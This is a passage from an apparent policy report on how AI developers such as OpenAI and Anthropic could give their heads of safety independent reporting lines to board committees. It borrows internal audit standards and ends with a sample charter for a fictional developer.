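Stan notes that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader. The merged organisation can evidently still hold back a model, since OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra that September after poor results in alignment tests. A reporting line to the board is meant for a different case, in which the head of safety objects but the executives want to go ahead.

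### The committee that can halt an OpenAI release

OpenAI has two boards. One governs the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and the other governs OpenAI Group PBC, which runs the business. OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. Under the restructuring of October 2025, the Foundation holds 26% of the company and can appoint and remove all of its directors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

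The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation's board and, according to the Foundation, governs safety and security practices across all of OpenAI, including the company. Stokel-Walker reports that, under a memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and California's attorney general, the committee can require changes to safety procedures, up to halting a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. An audit committee can press executives to fix a weak control, but it would rarely have this kind of authority over a product.

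The committee began with much less independence. When OpenAI (2024) announced it in May 2024, Altman, the chief executive, was one of its four members, and its job was to make recommendations to the full board. According to OpenAI, he was still a member when Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined later that year. A head of safety could hardly have used that committee to complain about Altman. He has since left the committee, and Kolter now chairs it.

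In September 2026 Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models. The Foundation says that in his government role he will stay out of all matters involving OpenAI and all model evaluations.

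In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimates the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He writes that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that by joining the board he neither endorses nor criticises OpenAI's practices.

The main benefit of such a director for a head of safety is that he can judge technical claims himself. If Jain told Christiano that a test had probably missed a model's real abilities, he could ask which methods her team had tried and judge the answer. A director without that background would have to trust either her or an executive who disagreed with her.

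Many of the Foundation's directors also govern the company, and Bret Taylor chairs both boards. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, sees this overlap as a weakness and told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee is better protected than the Foundation's board as a whole, because Kolter serves only on the Foundation's board and Christiano attends the company's board as a non-voting observer.

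A more practical weakness is that Kolter's committee can step in only if its members learn in time that there is something to question. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses risks and recommends safeguards, according to Stokel-Walker. Altman or someone he designates then decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

The Foundation's announcement of Christiano's appointment names no executive who reports to the committee. Kolter may already speak to Jain whenever he likes. But access that depends on a chair's habits can end when the chair leaves, and a new head of safety may not know about it. The committee needs a written rule that the head of safety can contact it without going through Glaese, Chen or Altman.

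### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, gives one executive a named role, the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the policy, Anthropic assesses the dangers of its models in Risk Reports. The chief executive and the officer make the final decision on whether the assessments are adequate and on the resulting plans for development or release, according to Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*.

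The officer therefore has more authority than most heads of safety but less independence than an auditor. The officer can tell directors what the evidence was, what remained uncertain and whether the chief executive wanted a different outcome, but cannot independently vouch for the decision.

Directors could also miss a dispute below the officer's level. Before each release, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team assesses whether the model could help cyberattackers, and the company may delay, restrict or withhold the model because of the findings. If the red team objected to a release but the chief executive and the officer both thought the objection was overblown, the officer would report to the board as someone who had already agreed to go ahead. Anthropic's board should therefore be able to hear from the head of the red team as well.

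The policy requires both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most directors, to explicitly approve a Risk Report in one situation. They must do so when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to risks that other companies' systems will create anyway.

It makes sense to be strict about this argument, since every developer can make it about every other. But somebody has to judge whether a Risk Report depends "heavily" on the comparison, and if the chief executive and the officer do so, they are deciding whether they need permission. Sharma asks who makes sure that the company obtains the required approvals before it proceeds. An internal auditor would be a good choice, because checking whether a company followed its own approval rules is ordinary audit work that requires little knowledge of AI.

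Apart from this situation, it is unclear when a release reaches the board. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law, told Stokel-Walker he did not think he had seen anything in the prospectus that explicitly required deferring to the board on such decisions.

### Who elects Anthropic's directors

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Its board has seven seats, and different groups elect the directors who fill them.

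Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes how the company's directors are elected. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of stock that generally lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors, currently four. Through a company called Founder LLC, the seven co-founders hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally, including the election of the other three directors. Neither the trust's stock nor this share carries any right to profits.

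The trust's majority is less secure than it appears. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, describes a check on one of the trust's four seats. If the trust chooses a director for that seat, or removes one without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees. Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and the company's president, sits on that committee. So the trust freely chooses three directors, the founders can choose three, and the employees could decide who gets the seventh seat in a serious conflict.

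In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. He expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left.

Vacancies also weaken the trust, because it can lose its board majority until it fills the empty seat. Jay Kreps, who held one of the trust's seats, resigned in May 2026, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The seat was still empty in late October, which left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders. Under the rules before the listing, the chief executive could break a tie.

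The trustees are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic. In October 2026 they were Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health specialist who chairs the trust; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was vacant, and the trustees choose who fills it. Frazier called the reliance on five people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and noted that the founders had helped select the first trustees.

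Outside shareholders have little power to intervene if the trustees neglect their job. Sharma explains that an investor or group can sue to enforce the trust agreement only if it has held at least 10% of a defined pool of voting shares for a year and keeps that much throughout the lawsuit. At the valuation of about $1.5 trillion that Reuters expected, most investors could not afford even a small fraction of that stake. The trustees, the company and Founder LLC have separate rights to enforce the agreement.

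The board's safety and risk committee may be the most important body for safety reports. In October its members were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carries the Reuters report. The trust elected Narasimhan, and loops infers by elimination that it also elected Liddell. The founders therefore cannot vote either of them out by themselves, which makes the two safer recipients for a complaint about the chief executive than most other directors.

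The committee has its own weaknesses. It has only two members, so if one is absent, a head of safety is left talking to a single director. Narasimhan also runs a large company, and neither man made his career in AI research. Narasimhan will know from the drug industry what delaying a product for more tests involves, but the committee would still need technical advisers whom it chooses itself.

### What the listing requires on internal audit

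The trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. This exempts it from some requirements, including the one to have an independent nominating committee, and Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee. The company must still have an independent audit committee.

Nasdaq has no internal audit rule, so Anthropic's directors can decide whether to create an internal audit function, whether it covers model safety as well as finance, and whether its head reports to them.

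### Which body counts as "the board"

In the IIA's standards, "board" means whichever body sits at the top of an organisation's governance. Depending on the organisation, that could be its directors, their audit committee or a group of trustees. In an organisation with several governing bodies, "board" means the body or bodies with the authority to give internal audit its mandate, role and responsibilities. A body that cannot give the function its powers or protect them does not count as the board, whatever its title.

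The definition is about auditors, but it works equally well for a head of safety. At OpenAI it points to two bodies, the Foundation's committee and the company's board. The committee can halt a release and is the right place for a warning about a model. But if the head of safety works for the company, the company's board has authority over the managers who set that person's budget and pay. That board would therefore have to adopt the charter that gives the head of safety access to the committee, and it should promise not to change the charter without the committee's consent.

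At Anthropic, the company's board is the obvious choice to receive the safety leader's reports, through its safety and risk committee. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can change who the directors are, but it does not manage executives or approve their budgets.

Members of the **audit committee** are strictly independent and used to questioning an auditor in private. However, they usually joined for their knowledge of finance and spend most of their meetings on the accounts. A head of safety whose subject comes last on the agenda will probably get ten hurried minutes. The committee is better suited to receiving reports from a separate safety auditor, whose methods its members already understand.

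Directors on a safety committee can build up knowledge of model safety over time, notice when this quarter's account differs from the last one, and meet at short notice before a release. The chief executive should not be a member, although Altman was at first a member of OpenAI's committee. Other directors may stop paying attention to safety because they assume the committee has it under control. It would help if one member also sat on the audit committee and could compare what the head of safety says with what the auditor finds.

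**The full board.** Usually only the full board can replace the chief executive, so the most serious warnings have to reach it eventually. But it is a poor regular audience because chief executives normally sit on their own boards. At Anthropic, the chief executive is a director and the president, his sister, is the chair, so a head of safety could speak to the directors without executives only if the company's two most senior people left the room. A yearly report to the full board, with more frequent reports to the committee, would keep the other directors informed without relying on full board meetings for candid discussion.

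A head of safety could report to **a nonprofit's board**. Its directors have a charitable purpose to defend and less reason than a company's directors to worry about the next quarter's results, although a large stake in the business gives them some. Reporting to them is only useful if the nonprofit has real power over the company. OpenAI's Foundation does, because it can remove the company's directors and its committee can stop a release. A nonprofit that only owned some shares could do little about a warning except pass it on.

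Trustees with no financial stake are appealing recipients for safety reports, but Anthropic's trust was built to choose directors, and replacing a director takes far longer than releasing a model. Mowshowitz thinks the trust still looks like a good governance body, not an AI safety body. If employees routinely took their concerns to the trustees, the directors might also become less well informed than the trustees who elect them.

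The trust does need direct information for one job, which is to approve certain Risk Reports. Before approving one, the trustees should hear from the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one person who worked on the tests. If the head of safety believes that the safety and risk committee itself has ignored a serious warning, he or she should go to the trustees next. Before the listing, according to loops, Anthropic had to notify the trust in advance of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. A duty to tell the trustees about an unresolved safety objection would be a modest addition.

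In most cases, the head of safety should report to a safety committee of independent directors, and the safety auditor should report to the audit committee. The safety committee should also receive copies of the auditor's findings. A small developer with a board of five could name two independent directors to receive the reports, instead of forming both committees, and let them hire an adviser.

### A developer inside a larger company

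Google DeepMind is a unit of Alphabet. A subsidiary can have its own board, but the parent company often fills it with the parent's executives, who are in no position to overrule their employer. A head of safety who reported to such a board would be much less independent than they seemed. The directors who could stop a release sit on the parent's board.

In an ordinary chain of management, a warning from the head of safety would go to the unit's chief, then to the parent's chief executive, and only then to the parent's directors. Those directors also oversee many other businesses, and they are used to ranking problems by their effect on the group's accounts. If a model helped someone attack a hospital's computers, the attack might cost Alphabet almost nothing that quarter.

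US bank regulation places the chief risk officer and the risk committee at the holding company, even though the loans and trades happen in its subsidiaries. An AI developer's parent company could similarly give one of its board committees explicit responsibility for model safety and let the developer's head of safety contact that committee directly. Alternatively, the parent could have its own head of safety, who would be closer to the directors but further from the models. That person would depend on the developer for information, much as JPMorgan's senior managers depended on its London office before the trading loss of 2012.

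xAI is also part of a larger group, led by Elon Musk. The same reasoning applies to it, with the added difficulty that the person at the top of the group is the founder.

Microsoft is the simplest case among these companies because it develops models itself, is the parent company of its group, and has no founder who controls the shareholder vote. Its directors mainly need to decide which committee is responsible for model safety and make sure that committee has enough time for it, given everything else Microsoft sells.

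### When founders control the votes

A director can meet every formal test of independence and still depend on one person for the seat. Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and, through shares with extra votes, its controlling shareholder. If Meta's head of safety told the directors that Zuckerberg was about to release a dangerous model, they would have to oppose the man who can decline to re-elect them in order to stop it. Lichtenberg (2026) compares Anthropic's share classes with arrangements like Meta's in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

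Founder control can also help safety. Investors who care only about the share price might punish a company for a six-month delay, and founders with a majority of the votes can ignore them. Anthropic makes a version of this argument in its filing, where it calls its co-founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Mowshowitz is less reassured by the filing and thinks it plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

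Both views can be right, depending on who disagrees. The founders' votes protect a delay to a release when the founders and the head of safety want it and the investors object. But when the founders want the release and the head of safety objects, which is the case a reporting line is mainly for, the same votes weaken the directors who hear the objection.

A company can still make the directors who receive the reports more independent of its founders. It can fill the safety committee with people the founders did not elect, as Anthropic appears to have done. It can also give directors longer terms, so that a founder who dislikes a decision has to wait before replacing them. Anthropic plans staggered three-year terms, but only after most of its co-founders have left and their special share no longer exists, when the founders' control will already have ended.

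A company can also put the committee's powers somewhere the founders cannot quietly change them, such as OpenAI's memorandum with California's attorney general. A board can quickly repeal its own resolution, but a company that goes back on an agreement with a state official should expect the official to notice. Where no such agreement exists, the company could at least promise to disclose when a member of the safety committee leaves early, and let the departing director publish the reasons.

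| Developer | Present position | Body that could receive reports | Piece to add or confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The interim head of safety systems reports to the vice president of research and safety, who reports to the chief research officer | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee | A written right to contact the committee directly, in a charter that the company's board also adopts |
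| Anthropic | The Responsible Scaling Officer shares the final decision on risk with the chief executive | The board's safety and risk committee, with the trust as a second recipient | Access for the head of the red team, and an auditor to check the officer's decisions |
| Google DeepMind | Unit of Alphabet | A committee of Alphabet's board | A route that bypasses both the unit's chief and Alphabet's chief executive |
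| Meta | The chief executive controls the shareholder vote | A committee of independent directors | Protection for directors who oppose the chief executive |
| xAI | Part of a larger group led by its founder | A committee of the parent's board | A direct route to the parent's directors, and protection for those who oppose the founder |
| Microsoft | Develops models within a large listed company that no founder controls | A safety committee, or the audit committee if it has time | A clear decision on which committee is responsible |

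## Dividing decisions between the board and the chief executive

After choosing which directors will receive the head of safety's reports, a developer has to decide how much control those directors will have over the position. A safety committee could hear every warning and still be unable to stop the chief executive from halving the safety team's budget or replacing its leader. Internal auditors have worked through these decisions one at a time, including those about the charter, the yearly plan, dismissal, and pay.

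The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) sets out the board's share of these decisions in its Global Internal Audit Standards, mostly as essential conditions, which directors are free to refuse. The board should approve the charter, plan and budget, and authorise the auditor's appointment and removal, but it should only "provide input" to management on the auditor's performance review and pay. According to the IIA's *Chief Audit Executive's Guide to Domain III* (2024), "board" here normally means the audit committee. For a head of safety, it would mean the safety committee.

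Directors who want more control can find stronger versions in other guidance and regulation. The Chartered IIA's *Internal Audit Code of Practice* (2025), from the profession's body in the UK and Ireland, is a benchmark of good practice that builds on the global standards. In the United States, the Federal Reserve's *Internal Audit Function and Its Outsourcing; Supplemental Policy Statement* applies to banking institutions with more than $10 billion in assets, and supervisors consider it when assessing those institutions. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, and OCC (2023) sets minimum standards for those with at least $50 billion in assets. OCC (2025) proposes raising that threshold to $700 billion to reduce the regulatory burden, so the standards would cover only the very largest banks.

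### The charter

The chief audit executive writes the charter and discusses it with directors and senior managers, and the board approves it. Managers can say what they expect from internal audit but cannot change the charter on their own.

The IIA wants the board to approve internal audit's budget, but it also lists budget approval among the administrative matters the charter should describe, along with expenses and the auditor's performance review. A finance chief could therefore cut the auditor's request by a third before the committee saw it, and the committee would still have approved the budget. A head of safety's charter should say that the committee receives the original request along with any changes executives want.

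The Chartered IIA wants companies to publish their internal audit charters. An AI developer could do the same with its head of safety's charter without revealing secrets. Employees would then know what the head of safety is entitled to see, and outsiders could notice if a later version removed the reporting line to the board.

Auditors should consider at least once a year whether their mandate still fits, and the IIA suggests reopening the discussion after a reorganisation, a change of senior managers or a new law. An AI developer could also reopen it when one of its models reaches a new capability threshold in the developer's safety framework.

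### The work plan and the release calendar

Under the global standards, the board approves internal audit's plan, and the chief audit executive tells directors and senior managers about any significant changes to it. Managers contribute by explaining the company's strategy and the risks they see. Under the UK code, the auditors' own view of the risks should be "informed, but not determined" by what managers and others tell them.

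A head of safety's plan would list which models the team will test, for which dangers and how thoroughly. Once the committee approves the plan, the head of safety can refuse when a product manager wants to skip a slow test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. But a yearly plan goes out of date quickly at a company that releases a major model every few months. The committee could instead approve a minimum set of tests for every release. Only the committee could remove tests from this minimum, but the head of safety could add others.

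Auditors do not set launch dates, but the Chartered IIA expects them to decide promptly whether an event such as a new product or an acquisition is risky enough to need their attention, and to assess whether the information behind the decision is fair and balanced. A head of safety who learns of a launch only a few days beforehand can't do either. At the least, the charter should give the head of safety advance notice of every planned release and a chance to comment before anyone promises customers a date.

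A company could go further and give its head of safety a veto. That would protect against a reckless release, but the head of safety would then share responsibility for every model released, as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer already does. This would give the head of safety a reason to defend those decisions later. Bank auditors have a weaker power that would suit a head of safety better. Under the Federal Reserve's guidance, they may recommend that a bank restrict a line of business until its controls work. A head of safety can likewise recommend delaying a release and leave the date to the chief executive, provided that the safety committee learns of the recommendation in time.

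### Money and computing time

The board approves internal audit's budget. At least once a year, it also discusses with the chief audit executive whether the function has enough people with the right skills. If it does not, the chief audit executive must tell the board how the shortage will affect the work. Management helps find the resources. Under the UK code, the audit committee should also disclose in the annual report whether it is satisfied that internal audit has enough resources.

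Board approval of a budget does not guarantee that it will be sufficient. The Internal Audit Foundation's *2026 North American Pulse of Internal Audit* (2026) surveyed 373 audit leaders in late 2025. Of these, 45% considered their funding mostly or completely sufficient, down from 53% a year earlier, and 30% considered it insufficient, up from 22%. The share whose budgets shrank rose from 11% to 19%. Department heads seldom think they have too much money, so the change between years is better evidence than either year's figures alone.

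A head of safety needs computing time as well as money. A team with $5 million left in its budget cannot test a model if every chip is busy training the next one. The charter should reserve a fixed amount of computing time for the safety team, with more of it available in the weeks before a release. Idle chips are expensive, so the research teams could borrow whatever the safety team isn't using, as long as the head of safety can take it back at short notice.

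### Access to models, records and logs

The IIA calls for unrestricted access to the data, records, people and property that auditors need, and it asks directors and senior managers to make this possible. The Chartered IIA adds a right to observe executive committee meetings and read the committee's papers. NEDonBoard's *Audit, risk and internal control*, a commentary for company directors, traces the right of attendance to the first version of the Chartered IIA's code in 2013, which followed regulators' concerns about the financial sector before the 2008 crisis. An auditor who observes these meetings learns about a new product while executives are still discussing it.

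A head of safety needs access to the company's unreleased models, including early versions, versions without safety filters and models that only employees use. Testing a model behind its filter shows how well the two work together, but not what the model could do if someone got around the filter.

The head of safety also needs the training records. Suppose a model stops giving dangerous answers on a test shortly after researchers trained it on very similar questions. The head of safety would want to know about that training before concluding that the model had become safer in general.

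Incident logs should arrive in their original form. A monthly summary from the research department may leave out the near misses or combine six small failures into one line. Someone who reads the originals can notice that all six had the same cause.

Security staff will object to "unrestricted" access, with good reason, because models could be stolen. The IIA pairs auditors' access with duties of confidentiality, and suggests encryption, monitoring and the withdrawal of digital permissions once auditors no longer need them. A developer can take the same approach by letting named members of the safety team run and examine any model inside the company's own systems, but not copy it.

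Managers can obstruct an auditor without refusing a request. The Institute of Internal Auditors - Australia's *Chief Audit Executive Roadblocks* (2026) lists delayed meetings, slow responses and filtered messages to the audit committee among the tactics. Delay does more damage to safety tests than to most audits, because a week's wait for a model can use up half of a two-week testing period. The charter should set a deadline for providing access and require any missed deadline to be reported to the committee's chair.

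Some of the causes on the Australian list lie with the auditors. A chief audit executive may be too easily swayed, or staff may be tired of answering similar questions from several teams. A developer with both a head of safety and a safety auditor could reduce that fatigue by having the two share records they have already collected.

### Appointment and removal

Under the global standards, the board authorises the chief audit executive's appointment and removal, and management provides input. The IIA suggests that directors consider reading candidates' résumés and joining interviews. Otherwise, a committee might simply approve the chief executive's only nominee. If the post falls vacant, the board should appoint an interim replacement. A developer should apply that rule too, because an interim head of safety may hold the post through several releases.

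The Chartered IIA makes the chair of the audit committee responsible for appointing the chief audit executive and deciding when to remove them. This is quick and makes one person accountable, but it leaves the auditor vulnerable if the chair is close to the chief executive. A head of safety would be better protected if the whole safety committee made these decisions.

A chief executive who cannot dismiss the head of safety could easily get around that limit by transferring half of the head's staff, creating a more senior safety post or moving the head under a new boss. The OCC partly prevents this at large banks by defining the chief audit executive and the chief risk executive as people one level below the chief executive. A developer's charter could require the committee's consent for a demotion, a new superior or the loss of a core team, as it would for a removal.

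Chief executives may object that they cannot run a company with a senior colleague they cannot dismiss. They could still propose a dismissal, and directors would have little reason to protect someone who performed badly. Suspected misconduct, however, can require action the same day. If the head of safety appeared to be leaking model weights, the chief executive would need to be able to suspend that person's access immediately and ask the committee for a decision afterwards.

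### Performance review and pay

The board has the least say over the performance review and pay of the head of internal audit, which management decides after asking the directors for input. The directors do approve internal audit's performance objectives each year, assess how well the function works, and join management in a yearly assessment of its head.

Letting the chief executive decide the auditor's pay while the board decides on dismissal has some logic, because the chief executive sees the auditor more often than directors do and knows what comparable executives earn. But it also lets management quietly punish an unwelcome report. Dismissing the auditor requires the board's authority and attracts attention, whereas a chief executive can attribute a small bonus to a difficult year.

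The profession is not entirely consistent about how to divide these decisions. The Internal Audit Foundation's survey defines functional reporting as oversight of several matters, including the auditor's evaluation and pay. That gives the board a larger role than the global standards do. British auditors and American bank supervisors also give directors more of these decisions.

| Decision about the chief audit executive | IIA | Chartered IIA | Federal Reserve | OCC |
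|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Board authorises, with management's input | Audit committee chair decides | Audit committee approves | Audit committee approves |
| Removal | Board authorises, with management's input | Audit committee chair decides | Not among the approvals listed | Audit committee approves |
| Performance review | Management decides, with the board's input | Audit committee chair decides, with the chief executive's views | Audit committee approves | Not among the approvals listed |
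| Pay | Management decides, with the board's input | Audit committee chair recommends to the pay committee | Audit committee approves | Audit committee approves |

The OCC has a nearly identical rule for chief risk executives, whose job is closer to a head of safety's than an auditor's is. The board or its risk committee approves their appointment, removal and yearly pay, even though they are part of management. An AI developer could therefore give its directors the same powers over its head of safety without treating that person as an auditor.

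Under the UK code, the head of internal audit's pay also should not depend directly or exclusively on the organisation's short-term performance. For a head of safety, this rules out bonuses for meeting launch dates, gaining users or reaching revenue targets. A bonus for blocking releases would be just as bad, because it would give executives a reason to dismiss every warning as self-interested. The committee could instead ask whether the team finished its tests when it said it would, warned people early and clearly, and found the problems that later came to light.

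Shares are harder to deal with than launch bonuses. Many AI developers pay senior staff partly in shares, whose value may jump after a successful launch, so a head of safety with no launch bonus could still lose a lot of money by delaying a launch. Paying the head of safety more in cash and less in shares, or barring them from selling shares for several years, would weaken the link between their pay and launches but not remove it completely.

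### Choosing the administrative superior

The IIA prefers that the chief audit executive report administratively to the chief executive, because this gives the auditor access to senior management and the standing to challenge it. The auditor can report to another senior officer if the company has suitable safeguards. The IIA warns about auditing an area run by the auditor's own superior, such as a finance chief's treasury, but the warning doesn't apply when that superior is the chief executive. The chief executive is responsible for the whole company, so including them in the warning would leave auditors with no executive to report to.

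The UK code also recommends the chief executive, but lets private companies choose another senior manager who protects internal audit's independence, if the audit committee's chair agrees. The Federal Reserve says an audit committee that chooses someone other than the chief executive should record its reasons and the safeguards in place, and check at least once a year that the auditor remains impartial. At large banks, the OCC allows only the chief executive or the audit committee to oversee the auditor's administrative affairs.

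Most organisations in the 2026 Pulse survey do something else. 85% of audit leaders report functionally to an audit committee, a board or something similar, rising to 95% at listed companies outside finance. Administrative reporting lines vary much more among the 370 people who answered that question.

| Organisation | Chief executive, president or political body | Finance chief | Other executive | Board or audit committee |
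|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial services | 47% | 21% | 28% | 4% |
| Listed companies outside finance | 9% | 78% | 11% | 2% |
| Private companies outside finance | 7% | 65% | 28% | Under 2% |
| Nonprofits outside finance | 27% | 33% | 37% | 3% |
| Public sector outside finance | 60% | 9% | 25% | 6% |
| All | 35% | 38% | 23% | 4% |

The overall figure of 35% overstates how often companies follow the IIA's preference, because nearly half of that group works in the public sector. At listed companies outside finance, fewer than one audit leader in ten follows it. The 7% figure for private companies is unreliable because it represents about two of only 29 participants. Audit leaders in finance report to the chief executive much more often, which is consistent with pressure from bank supervisors, although the survey cannot prove that supervisors caused the difference.

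The Journal of Accountancy, citing Richard Chambers, then president of the IIA, wrote that audit leaders had traditionally reported to the finance chief, which partly explains why many still do. The share who do may now be falling. In the survey published a year earlier, 43% of audit leaders reported to a finance chief, 35% to a chief executive and 18% to another executive (Jacka, 2025, *What Lies Beneath the Pulse*). The finance chiefs' share has since dropped by five points, but the gain went entirely to executives other than the chief executive.

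Jacka, a retired auditor who writes for the IIA's magazine, argues, citing several unnamed studies, that reporting to the finance chief skews auditors towards financial work. The Pulse figures are compatible with this. Listed companies outside finance devote 34% of their audit plans to financial reporting, compared with 16% across all organisations. But auditors at listed companies would probably spend a lot of time on Sarbanes-Oxley work whoever they reported to.

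The Chartered IIA's *The case for an independent reporting line* describes more serious harm, including sanitised reports, withheld information and plans that managers force on the auditor. It gives no data on how often these happen. The case against the finance line therefore rests mostly on the incentives that reporting to finance creates and on auditors' experience, rather than on measured results.

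A company could avoid the problem by having the committee handle administration too, but Jacka considers this a waste of the committee's time and fears that busy directors would approve whatever the auditor submitted. A safety committee would face the same difficulty if it had to approve routine expenses such as hotel bills.

### Reporting to the head of research

Some developers will want the head of safety to report administratively to the head of research. OpenAI has a similar arrangement, with one executive in between. This reporting line has the same problem as an internal auditor reporting to the finance chief, but the problem is worse. An outside firm could audit the finance chief's treasury, leaving the company's own auditor free to examine factories, sales and computer security. A head of safety has hardly any work outside the head of research's area. Nearly every test concerns a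 model that the head of research's staff trained, and a bad result delays the head of research's project.

The head of research would also approve the safety team's travel and new hires, and would probably influence how many chips it got. None of these decisions overrules a safety finding, but a head of safety who needs their boss to approve two more engineers has a reason to be accommodating.

At large banks, the OCC does not allow any executive from a "front line unit" to oversee the risk managers or the internal auditors. These units include those that take risks to generate revenue, so a research department that trains the models a developer sells would fall into the same category.

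The main argument for having the head of safety report to the research chief is that closeness to research brings influence and early knowledge. The same argument applies to OpenAI's merger of safety and research. A research chief who gives the head of safety two hours a week could also be a better boss than a chief executive who is usually away raising money.

Most of these benefits do not depend on who approves the head of safety's expenses. Safety engineers can sit with the research teams while reporting to the head of safety. The head of safety can have a right to attend research meetings, as auditors can attend executive meetings under the UK code. These arrangements should help the safety team learn about research early, but they are less certain to give it influence, because researchers may listen more readily to someone who shares their boss and can hold the real discussion elsewhere.

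A developer can keep some of that influence by dividing the work. Staff who invent safer training methods need to change how researchers build models, so they could stay under the head of research. Those who judge whether a model is ready for release should answer to someone else. The drawback is that the two groups may work together less closely, and the testers may learn about new methods later than they would in a single department.

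A good relationship with the current head of research is a poor reason to choose that reporting line. Jacka recalls an auditor whose department had stopped reporting to the chief executive and begun reporting to the chief operating officer. The auditor welcomed the change because the head of audit got on better with the chief operating officer. Jacka asked what would happen when someone who disliked auditing took over that job.

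At some small developers, the chief executive also runs research, so the usual advice would have the head of safety report to the person whose models they test. It might then be better for the head of safety to report administratively to the chief operating officer or the top lawyer. Because either of those executives would still work for the chief executive, the safety committee would have to approve the choice and keep control of the head of safety's performance reviews and pay. A developer that insists on having the head of safety report to whoever runs research should do the same, and also adopt the Federal Reserve's conditions of written reasons and a yearly check.

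### A one-page charter

Calder AI is a fictional private developer with 600 employees. Its safety committee consists of three independent directors, and its head of safety reports administratively to the chief executive. Calder's charter divides the decisions as follows.

| Decision | Who proposes | Who decides | Who else must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter and any changes | Head of safety, after talking to the chief executive | Safety committee | Full board and all staff |
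| Minimum tests for every release | Head of safety | Safety committee | Chief executive and head of research |
| Extra tests | Safety team | Head of safety | Head of research |
| Safety budget, staff numbers and reserved chips | Head of safety, with the chief executive's written comments | Safety committee, within the full board's budget for the company | Finance chief |
| Taking back reserved chips | Chief executive | Safety committee chair, within two days | Head of safety, before the decision |
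| Refusing access to a model, training record or incident log | Whoever holds it | Chief executive, in writing, within one working day | Safety committee chair |
| Release date | Head of product | Chief executive, after hearing from the head of safety | Safety committee, 30 days ahead, and immediately if the head of safety recommends a delay |
| Appointment, including an interim head | Chief executive and safety committee chair, after a joint search | Safety committee | Full board |
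| Dismissal, demotion or a new superior | Chief executive | Safety committee, after hearing from the head of safety | Full board |
| Suspension for suspected misconduct | Chief executive | Chief executive, for up to ten days | Safety committee chair, the same day |
| Yearly objectives and performance review | Safety committee chair, with the chief executive's written views | Safety committee | Head of safety |
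| Pay | Safety committee chair | Board's pay committee | Chief executive |
| Expenses, leave and payroll | Head of safety | Chief executive | Nobody, unless a refusal holds up testing |

The time limits are starting points, and no professional standard prescribes them. A company with frequent small updates might require 30 days' notice for new models and only a week's for minor changes. The charter would also need clauses on private meetings with directors and on unresolved objections to a release.

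Suppose Calder's head of research wants more chips for a training run in March, but the safety team has reserved some of the chips that month to test a model due in April. The head of safety can lend them to research if the tests can wait. If she refuses, the chief executive can ask the committee's chair to reassign them, and the chair has to hear from her before deciding. The chief executive may well be right, for instance if the April model is a minor update that needs little testing.

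The chair has another job and may be unreachable when the request arrives. Calder therefore needs a second director to act as deputy, and a rule that the safety team keeps its chips if neither director answers in time. Similarly, a dismissal should not take effect until the committee has voted on it.

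## Running private sessions with directors

At Calder AI, the fictional developer, three directors decide whether the head of safety keeps her job. They also need to hear from her without the chief executive present. At an ordinary committee meeting, she would describe the company's tests in front of the chief executive, who approves her expenses and comments on her performance. Internal auditors have the same problem and address it by meeting directors in private sessions that executives don't attend. American companies usually call these "executive sessions".

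The NYSE requires a listed company's audit committee to meet separately with management, the internal auditors and the external auditors. The exchange thought separate sessions might bring more problems to the committee's attention than joint ones, according to its commentary on the draft rule in the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2003). Management's session also lets a finance chief who thinks the auditors are wasting people's time say so without them present.

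The draft rule sets no frequency for these meetings beyond "periodically". The IIA's standards list private meetings among the essential conditions for the board, and its guidance recommends at least one a year and describes quarterly meetings as a leading practice. The *Audit Committee Guide* (2023) from the law firm Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz advises committees to see the internal auditors separately after each meeting on the company's quarterly or annual reports.

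### Putting the session on the calendar

The committee's chair should put a private session on the agenda of every regular meeting, whether or not anyone has news. In *Interacting with Audit Committees*, a report for the IIA's research foundation, Rittenberg tells chief audit executives that waiting for an invitation and asking for a private meeting are both poor options. He wants both the committee's charter and internal audit's to provide for regular sessions.

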